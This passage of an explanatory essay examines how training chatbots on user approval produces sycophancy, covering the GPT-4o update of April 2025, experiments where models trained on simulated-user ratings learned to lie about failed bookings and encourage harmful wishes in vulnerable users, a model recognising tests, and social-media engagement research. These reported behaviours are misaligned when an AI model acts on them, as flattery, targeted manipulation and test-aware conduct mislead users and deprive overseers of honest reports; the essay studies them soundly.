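The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that no unmeasured factor affects both who receives the treatment and how they do, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy means that once researchers know someone's early measurements and starting characteristics, knowing whether she had the treatment doesn't help them predict her later outcome. Comparability means that the same early measurements and starting characteristics predict the same later outcomes in the trial as in the older data. The older data must also include people whose measurements and characteristics are similar to those in the trial.

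Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't tell from the two sets of data whether surrogacy and comparability both hold. Researchers can test these assumptions only if they have later outcomes for people who received the treatment, as Athey and colleagues did for job training. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme.

Surrogacy could fail if a new kind of AI affected people in ways nobody thought to measure. The index is right in the email example only because somebody measured practice. If the AI also made the user less willing to attempt hard things alone, and that mattered later, the index would not include that effect. Adding more measures helps, but researchers have to guess which ones to add before they have seen how the AI affects people over several years.

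An AI could break comparability by raising satisfaction in an unusual way. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. People who click on informative adverts often go on to buy something, but clickbait attracts people who have no interest in the product, so a sales prediction based on clicks alone would be too high. In most older data, people who rated their lives at 8 had friends, decent work or good health. Someone who rates her life at 8 because a chatbot admires her may fare very differently over the next five years. The older data may also include few people who were very satisfied and did almost nothing unaided, in which case the index would have to extrapolate.

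Training an AI on the index would make both problems worse. The developer would be searching through thousands of versions of the AI for the one that most raises the index, whereas nobody had searched for the version of the Californian programme that most improved the first six quarters. Such a search would tend to find versions that raise the index without raising later welfare, for the reasons behind Goodhart's law. The index is therefore safer as a check on a finished system than as a target for training, though a developer who keeps rejecting versions until one passes is also optimising for it.

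The method can't predict the long-run trajectory because it needs older data in which the later outcome has already happened, and no society has lived with this kind of AI for decades.

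## How training on approval rewards pleasing answers

A developer who trains a chatbot on approval signals is searching for answers that people rate highly, and Goodhart's law applies to that search. The developer collects comparisons between answers, uses them to build a reward model, trains the chatbot with that model, and then uses live ratings and usage figures to decide whether to release the result. A bias toward pleasing answers can enter with the comparisons and grow in the later stages.

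### Fitting the reward model

Suppose someone asks whether her business plan is ready to show a bank, and it isn't. An honest answer explains that her sales forecast is far too high, and deserves 8 out of 10 for usefulness and 3 for pleasantness. A flattering answer praises the plan and suggests a few small changes, and deserves 5 for usefulness and 8 for pleasantness. If raters weight the two qualities equally, the honest answer scores 5.5 and the flattering one 6.5.

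Raters won't all choose the same answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for their choices, $P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=1/(1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B)))$, so the flattering answer, which leads by one point, wins about 73 per cent of comparisons.

Fitting the reward model works in the other direction, from choices to scores. The developer sees the choices and looks for the scores that make them most likely. If the flattering answer wins 731 comparisons out of 1,000, the best-fitting gap is ln(731/269), or about one point. The reward model then scores the flattering answer a point higher, but the score doesn't show that the answer was less useful, because each choice combines flattery and usefulness into one verdict. The model also scores answers that nobody has rated, so if praise often wins, it may give extra points for praise in answers to quite different questions.

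The result depends heavily on the weights. If pleasantness counts for a quarter of the score instead of half, the honest answer scores 6.75 and the flattering one 5.75, so the honest answer wins 73 per cent of the time. The two tie when pleasantness counts for three eighths.

Nobody knows the true weights, and they surely vary with the rater and the question. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

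### Training against the reward model

Training against the reward model usually penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training that works perfectly multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot could give only the two answers about the business plan, and at first flattered the user 10 per cent of the time.

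| Penalty $\beta$ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

Every row uses the same raters and the same reward model. The raters chose the honest answer more than a quarter of the time, but with a weak enough penalty the chatbot almost never gives it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when this happens in general. Whether training makes the model agree with the user more or less often depends on how agreement is correlated with reward among the answers the model already gives. With a small amount of training, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers that don't, and rarer if they have a lower one. Preference training can therefore also reduce sycophancy, for example when raters can easily see that the user is wrong.

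The same paper proposes a correction that stops agreement from rising during this stage and otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. The correction would not remove any sycophancy the model already had.

### Why the data contain nothing about later

Each entry in a preference dataset typically holds a question, two answers and a record of which one the rater chose. If raters made exactly the same choices in two worlds, the datasets would be identical, even if people who followed the flattering answers did well in one world but were turned down by the bank and lost their savings in the other. The same training would then produce the same chatbot in both worlds. Collecting a million more comparisons wouldn't help, because those would be identical too.

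Raters often have no stake in the outcome. Developers pay people to compare answers to questions that somebody else asked, so a paid rater who prefers the reply telling a woman to resign doesn't risk her own job. Users who click a thumbs-up do live with the consequences, but they usually click before seeing them. Raters also tend to score one response at a time. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* points out that this misses anything that builds up over a long relationship with a chatbot, even if every single response looks harmless.

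### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

After its release process went wrong, OpenAI described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, carried out safety tests, and had experienced staff talk to each new version. It then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage patterns with those of other users.

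Approval therefore counted twice, once in training and once in the decision to release. An A/B test is a poor check on flattery because if users' ratings favoured flattery enough to train it into the model, users will probably like it in the test too.

OpenAI already used several reward signals, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The April update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, added another based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the business plan example, this would be like raising the weight on pleasantness from a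 quarter to a half.

The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

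OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

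This is good evidence that users' approval can favour a model that its developer considers worse. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also provides little evidence about later welfare, because users had the new version for only a few days and OpenAI's account includes no measurements of how they fared afterwards.

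User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem within two days of the full release. The flattery was blatant enough for people to object. A milder version that pleased people just as much might have stayed in place for months.

### What models learned from simulated users

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model might learn if a developer trained it directly on user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. Their training method uses single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They collected conversations and ratings, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

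They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
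| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few cycles. At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded it, which real people who want help with a drug problem seem unlikely to do. So in the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues cut the share of such users to 2 per cent. The model learned to identify these users from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating nearly everyone else properly.

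Training for approval can favour a model that gives harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users like it. In an invented example, 98 out of 100 users approve of sound advice 90 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 20 per cent of the time, and the rates are reversed for the other two. A model that gives everyone sound advice has an average approval rate of 88.6 per cent. One that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets 21.4 per cent. One that gives sound advice to the 98 and harmful encouragement to the two gets 90 per cent. Training for approval favours the third model, and so would an A/B test that compared averages.

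Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, but this made little difference in the therapy setting, even when it supplied up to three quarters of the data. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting it led the model to deceive users in a way that is harder to detect. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, the model asked users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

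Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers, the models scored the same as before training.

These experiments demonstrate an incentive but don't show how often commercial chatbots act on it. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and describe the risky-action setting as unrealistic. They used small models, now more than two years old, and developers today combine ratings with many other signals. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its answers to the rater's weaknesses as it can with a user. But the incentive remains when a developer trains on users' own ratings.

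### How users rated Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations between Claude and real users from a single week in December 2025. They had a Claude model rate how far each conversation put the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions at risk. When they checked the model's severity ratings against human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level on a four-level scale.

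Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Even so, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

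In most of these conversations, users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and Claude gave them a verdict or a script rather than steering them on its own initiative. When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, Claude had usually enthusiastically confirmed what the user already thought, and it rarely invented anything. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on approval, since people like having their views confirmed.

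Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In this sample, approval was above average for risky conversations but below average for those in which a user's judgements or actions had already been distorted.

By contrast, users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, including some who had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Collecting ratings later, even after six months, would not correct this for a user who still thinks her colleagues are plotting against her, because people regret a belief only after they find out that it is false.

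The ratings are limited evidence because each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. The regret is also hard to classify without a comparison group. Someone who sent an apology that Claude wrote, and then wished he hadn't, seems to have gained at first and been harmed later, but he might have sent something worse on his own.

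Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's own training would reward such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best. If the reward model favoured replies that took over the user's judgement, as users did, selecting from more answers should have made those replies more common, but the rate hardly changed. A careful developer's reward model can therefore be less biased towards such replies than raw thumbs-up data, but this one didn't make them less common either.

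### Sycophancy in 2026

Developers now test for sycophancy, and their results have improved. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. However, "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. If the two changes are connected, training against flattery can go too far and produce a chatbot that, for example, talks someone out of a sound business plan.

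All such tests call for caution, because a model that recognises a sycophancy test could be franker in it than it is with users. The same system card reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned much more often than earlier models did that it might be in a test, and that its internal workings suggested it could largely tell tests from real use. Anthropic found that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

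In an independent test, researchers at the technical university of Würzburg-Schweinfurt wrote 192 questions in which someone describes their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it, and asks whether it is all right. In one, a man tells his parents about his siblings' money troubles and asks whether it isn't natural that his parents come to trust him more. The chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten, according to БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a report from Bulgaria's national broadcaster. Some went along with the user when the behaviour was in a moral grey area, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid an argument. Alibaba's Qwen called the man's behaviour with his parents "healthy and mature", while Claude pointed out several warning signs.

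That study tested models that were at least a year old, so it can't show how current ones behave. Each test was a single question and answer, whereas people usually talk to chatbots for much longer. БНТ Новини adds that in Google's own tests, the newest Gemini model still scores below the level Google considers well balanced.

Models can become more likely to yield to a user over a longer exchange. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* mentions a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that many models can state the facts about climate change but quickly abandon them when a user objects. The journalist then argued with the free version of ChatGPT, making false claims and inventing a study to support them. ChatGPT kept to the scientific consensus throughout, but it told her early on that she was partly right, and when she threatened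 to leave, it apologised for having been too defensive. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that a chatbot can stay accurate while its tone becomes more deferential, which a test that scores only factual accuracy would miss.

Less sycophancy also doesn't guarantee better outcomes for users. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even though Anthropic says its newer models are less sycophantic than older ones. The researchers couldn't tell why. People may have started bringing more personal matters to Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, because some users hand over decisions to a chatbot even when it isn't flattering them.

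### Where approval is a good guide

For many questions, what pleases a user and what helps her are nearly the same. Someone who asks for a formula to add up a column of figures can paste it into her spreadsheet and see straight away whether it works. Suppose a cheerful answer contains a broken formula and a curt one contains a working formula. Before she tries them, the two answers might get the same scores as the two about the business plan. After she tries them, the cheerful answer's pleasantness falls from 8 to 3 because the broken formula annoys her, and the curt answer's rises from 3 to 8. With the same equal weights as before, the curt answer now scores 8 overall and the cheerful one 4, so the curt answer wins 98 per cent of comparisons.

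OpenAI makes a similar point in its account of the GPT-4o episode, defending thumbs-down ratings as useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. Developers can also learn from ratings that an answer was confusing, too long or off topic, which users can judge better than anyone else. A pleasant tone has some value too, since people are more likely to read and use advice that doesn't insult them.

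Approval becomes less reliable when the user can't see the result. In the booking experiment, the simulated users could easily have judged success if they had seen the error message. They couldn't see it, so lying earned good ratings. Even code can mislead someone who only glances at it. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that preference training can lead models to convince raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right.

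The overall risk depends partly on how often users can quickly check a chatbot's answers. About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations in the December sample involved software, where people can often run the code and see whether it works. Conversations about relationships, health and society were much less common. In those, a user may wait months to find out whether the advice was good.

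## What engagement-optimised platforms have shown

Social media companies were adjusting their products to people's behaviour long before developers trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings. These companies mostly optimise engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. Researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to stop using the platforms for a while, and have asked others whether they would rather the platforms didn't exist.

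### How platforms rank a feed

A feed has room for only a few of the posts a user could see, so the platform has to decide which go at the top. For each post, a program trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of response in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

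The platform then turns the predictions into a score. In an invented example, a like is worth 1 point and a reply is worth 20, whether the reply is friendly or angry. A friend's holiday photo has a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. An insulting political post has a 5 per cent chance of each, so it scores 0.05 + 1, or 1.05, and is shown first.

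Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter users wanted the tweets its algorithm showed them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. But users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the newest ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and left readers angrier (by 0.27), though a little happier too (by 0.12).

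Platforms could ask people what they want instead of watching what they do. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so a platform with millions might do better.

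### Two selves sharing one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will take it away.

The model describes a user who looks at posts or videos one after another and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the model treats this self's preferences as what the user really wants.

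- The reflective self gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until she has had enough. After each item, the probability that she still wants more is $q$, so on average she wants $1/(1-q)$ items.
- Each item costs her $W$, which is the value of what she could have been doing instead.
- With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness.

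Once the reflective self has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. On average that takes another $p/(1-p)$ items, which cost her $W$ each and give her nothing. Her expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. The table shows what happens when $W=1$, $\bar v=1.5$ and $q=0.9$.

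| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform measures only how long people stay. As sessions grow from 10 items to 15, it appears to be succeeding, but the user's benefit falls from 5 to zero. If the content becomes slightly more moreish, she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises time spent always leaves the user with no net benefit.

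The platform could also have reached 15 items by showing things that held the reflective self's interest for longer. With no moreishness and $q$ raised to 14/15, her net benefit would be 7.5. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which change it has made. The platform in this model wants to make its users happy, but it wrongly assumes that people stay because they are glad to.

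Moreishness isn't always bad, because tempting things are often enjoyable too. If the average value of an item in the example rises with moreishness, as $1.5+0.4p$, the user does best at $p=0.5$, with 11 items and a net benefit of 6. But time spent keeps rising with $p$ beyond that point, until she looks at almost 19 items per session and her net benefit is again zero.

The model also suggests why a short test can lead a platform to reject a good change. If half of a platform's potential users value each item at 1.5 and the other half at 1.3, then when $p$ is 0.8, the first half look at 14 items per session and the second half stay away. If the platform cuts $p$ to two thirds, the first half immediately drop to 12 items, and a two-week test on current users shows a loss. But the platform is now worth using for the second half too. Once they find this out and begin looking at 12 items each,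 total use is about 70 per cent higher than before.

In this model, a user is never worse off than if the platform didn't exist, because she correctly predicts how a session will go and skips it if it would leave her worse off. Her loss from moreishness is the difference in value between this feed and a better one. The platform could harm her only if she misjudged her own behaviour or if other people's use affected her.

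### Self-control and habit

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) found evidence that people misjudge their own behaviour. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes the experiment, which had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods. Some participants learned at the start of the second period that they could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use in the third. Some received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, and they usually couldn't override those limits straight away.

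People who could set limits used social media substantially less, even though someone with perfect self-control could simply stop without a limit. The effects of the bonus also outlasted the payments, which suggests that social media use is partly habit.

The early announcement of the bonus also let the researchers test whether people realise that using an app today makes it harder to resist tomorrow, since anyone who did had a reason to cut back before the payments began. They concluded that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. In their economic model, self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the researchers measured the fall in use directly.

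In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self would never open an app it would regret opening. Real people apparently do, and habit then makes the next visit more likely. But wasting half an hour a day doesn't necessarily make someone noticeably less happy. To find out whether social media affects people's mood, researchers have to get them to stop using it.

### What happens when people stop

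*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. Meta, which owns both platforms, put invitations at the top of people's feeds. The researchers enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $25 a week.

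Researchers randomly assigned 27 per cent of participants to receive $150 for staying off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The others received $25 for staying off for only the first of those weeks, so everyone experienced deactivating an account. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

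People who left Facebook for the full six weeks reported an emotional state 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group's. The improvement for people who left Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

Some participants also let the researchers track their phones. Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but about three quarters of that time went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes, and nearly all of it went to other apps. So the experiment mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with the rest of the phone. It is good evidence that people, at least on Facebook, felt slightly worse than they would have doing what replaced it, but it doesn't show how they would have felt if nothing had replaced it.

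Participants wanted money to give up something they felt slightly better without, and even with $150 at stake, 15 to 20 per cent of the group were on the platform on a typical day. Habit may explain part of this. People may also expect to miss the platform more than they do, or may care about things a mood question doesn't measure, such as keeping up with a cousin abroad. A hedonist would say that people who care about such things are giving up money for something that doesn't benefit them unless it makes them feel better in some other way. A desire theorist could say that they benefit anyway, if they are getting what they want.

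*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) reports an earlier experiment that also paid people to deactivate Facebook and whose results covered 1,637 people. It found that deactivation helped people more if they had started out in a worse emotional state. The much larger 2025 study found no significant difference of that kind.

### The collective trap

Leaving a platform is also harder when everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, point out that a popular product can make life worse for people who don't use it, for example because their friends make plans on it.

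In a hypothetical example, compared with a world where nobody has a particular app, a student is $10 a month worse off if all her friends have it and she doesn't, and $2 a month worse off if she joins them. She would therefore pay up to $8 a month to keep her account, but also up to $2 a month to have the app removed for everyone. An economist who looked only at the $8 would wrongly conclude that the app benefits her.

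*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured what more than 1,000 US college students would pay for access to TikTok and Instagram under various conditions. Almost all students who used social media would pay for access as things stood, according to the Hamilton Project's summary (2026), yet many wished the platforms didn't exist. The usual method, which takes everyone else's use as given, showed that the platforms benefited users. When the researchers included the effects on non-users, they found that the platforms made people worse off on balance.

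This is direct evidence that people can gain individually and lose as a group, though only for students and only by their own valuation. Few of them are likely to have experienced student life without social media, so they may misjudge how much they would like it. The experiment also measured what they would prefer, which may differ from what would be better for them.

The deactivation experiments couldn't detect a collective loss, because most of the participants' friends stayed on the platform. Facebook opened to one college after another in 2004 and 2005, so researchers could come closer to measuring such a loss by comparing colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet. A study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which Allcott and colleagues cite, found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so engagement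 ranking can't have been the cause.

### How large are the effects?

Sceptics can reasonably call the measured effects small. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average change across both platforms and all three questions was equivalent to about one person in 26 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, so quitting Facebook had 22 per cent of that effect and quitting Instagram had 15 per cent.

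Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week had found improvements of 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations. Both extremes came from studies of about 150 people. The average, weighted towards the more precise studies, was 0.11, nearly twice the later figure for Facebook.

Hundreds of other studies only compare heavy users with light users, or follow the same people as their use changes. When Allcott and colleagues tried these methods on their own data, the results differed unpredictably from the experimental ones, and some pointed in the wrong direction. That weakens any argument that relies on such correlations to show that social media is harmful or harmless.

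Much of the public argument is about adolescents. Researchers disagree about how the platforms affect them, and the 2025 experiment included only adults. Its closest evidence comes from women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram. Every other group of Instagram users improved by less than half as much. On Facebook, though, people over 35 benefited more than younger people. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so both patterns could be partly due to chance.

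On a separate measure, distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of people in that age group by about 17 per cent of that amount. We can't infer that Instagram caused 17 per cent of the rise in distress, because spending five extra weeks away from an app is too different from fifteen years of everyone using it.

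Facebook could also be making some users much worse off, since the small average would be the same if leaving improved the mood of one user in twenty by 1.2 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest. But the participants knew they were in an experiment and reported their own moods, which may have exaggerated the benefit. Fewer than one per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, so the result may not apply to the rest.

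There is even less evidence that ranking itself does lasting damage. Twitter's algorithm made users feel worse about their political opponents immediately after reading the tweets it selected. But Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and colleagues that found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

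### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot developers can also see what people do more easily than how it affects them. When OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users, it compared usage patterns, among other things. A longer conversation may mean that the chatbot is useful, or that the user wants to stop but hasn't. The two-selves model applies to both products, and counting messages won't show which explanation is right.

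A thumbs-up requires the user to make a judgement, so it is more like the answers that Milli and colleagues collected than like lingering on a tweet. Training on ratings may therefore avoid rewarding some of what engagement ranking rewards, such as posts that people stare at but dislike. But the Twitter users also favoured their own political side in their answers, which resembles the preference for agreement that makes chatbots sycophantic.

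Self-control problems may be milder with a chatbot than with a feed. A feed supplies the next item automatically, whereas a chatbot normally waits for the user to write something, which gives the user a chance to reflect and leave. Many conversations also end naturally once the user has what they came for, such as a working spreadsheet. But a chatbot could weaken these protections by ending every answer with a tempting offer to continue, and a conversation held for company has no obvious end.

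A chatbot could be harder to stop using than a platform, because a platform has to choose from posts that already exist, while a chatbot can write each reply for one person. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host who can engineer crisps to maximise how many a guest eats, and the comparison fits a chatbot even better. Whether a company would want longer sessions depends partly on how it earns money. They bring in more advertising revenue, but they add to the cost of serving a customer who pays a flat monthly fee.

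The collective trap applies least directly to chatbots. Someone without Instagram may miss a party, but a chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends have it. Competition could still create pressure to use one. A student whose classmates all use AI to improve their coursework may feel she has to use it too, even if she would prefer that nobody did.

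## What weeks of chatbot use do to mood, attachment and wellbeing

Preference data mostly show how people respond to a chatbot before they tire of it or grow attached to it. When researchers follow people for weeks, the lift in mood shrinks in most trials, people become more reluctant to give the chatbot up, and their general wellbeing hardly changes. Some trials also suggest that people would have benefited more from spending the time on something else. No trial of an ordinary chatbot has clearly shown harm to the average user, but few trials have compared people who use chatbots with people who don't.

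### Habituation, liking and wanting

Someone who moves into a flat above a bakery enjoys the smell for a week or two and then barely notices it. This fading of a pleasant response with repetition is called habituation. She loses some pleasure, but nothing else if she would happily live elsewhere.

Habituation matters more when the drive to seek an experience outlasts the pleasure. Psychologists call the pleasure liking and the drive wanting. In the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated the two in rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still liked sugar, licking their lips when they tasted it as healthy rats do. Many smokers have the opposite problem and crave cigarettes they no longer much enjoy. Parfit's imagined drug is an extreme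 case of wanting without liking, since it creates a strong desire for the next injection but gives no pleasure.

How often people return to a chatbot mostly measures how much they want to use it, while their ratings are closer to a measure of how much they like using it. The two measures usually match after one conversation, so a developer can't tell from that conversation whether they will diverge later.

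### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues designed their month-long trial to test this. They assigned participants to discuss either emotional matters or politics. They also varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user, using five versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, that ranged from cold to very warm.

To make them, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, and used them to find a steering vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding the full vector made the model act as if it wanted a relationship with the user, and subtracting it made the model act distant. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of following them. In tests with requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends", models given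 only instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, so participants given a cold chatbot could do little to make it warmer.

Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,820 completed the final session. Most of the 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once answered follow-up questions about a month later. Some estimates differ slightly between versions of the paper.

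People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first week, and 4 points more engaging by the fourth. Conversations with warm chatbots also left people in a better mood than conversations with cold ones did, by 2.5 points in one version of the paper and 2.9 in another. That difference shrank by about 0.08 points per session, or roughly 1.5 points from the first session to the twentieth.

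Wanting, by contrast, increased. Separation distress, or how upset people said they would be to lose the chatbot, was 6 points higher among people with warm chatbots. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster with warm chatbots. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. A month with a warm chatbot also raised people's desire to seek companionship from AI in future by 5.8 points, whereas a single conversation with one had no effect a month later. Meanwhile, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warm chatbots.

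Attachment that outlasts novelty isn't always a bad sign. As Kirk and colleagues point out, it also happens in good marriages and friendships. But friends usually come to understand each other better as they grow closer, whereas these users felt less understood.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen during the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
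|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45% | 23% |
| Wanting fell or did not develop | 13% | 19% |

The share of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less (the top right box) was 23 per cent, close to the roughly 25 per cent expected if both trends had gone up or down at random. The differences between chatbots are better evidence. For every 20 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person ended up in this group. The difference was one extra person in 12 when people who discussed emotional matters with a warm chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

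People found the moderately warm version most appealing and grew most attached to it, while the warmest version put some people off. A developer who chose the most appealing level of warmth could therefore unintentionally choose the one that creates the most attachment.

Some of the attachment may have come from the model agreeing with people rather than from its warmth. In a separate test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest, though these settings were slightly more extreme than those in the trial.

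### What the month did to wellbeing

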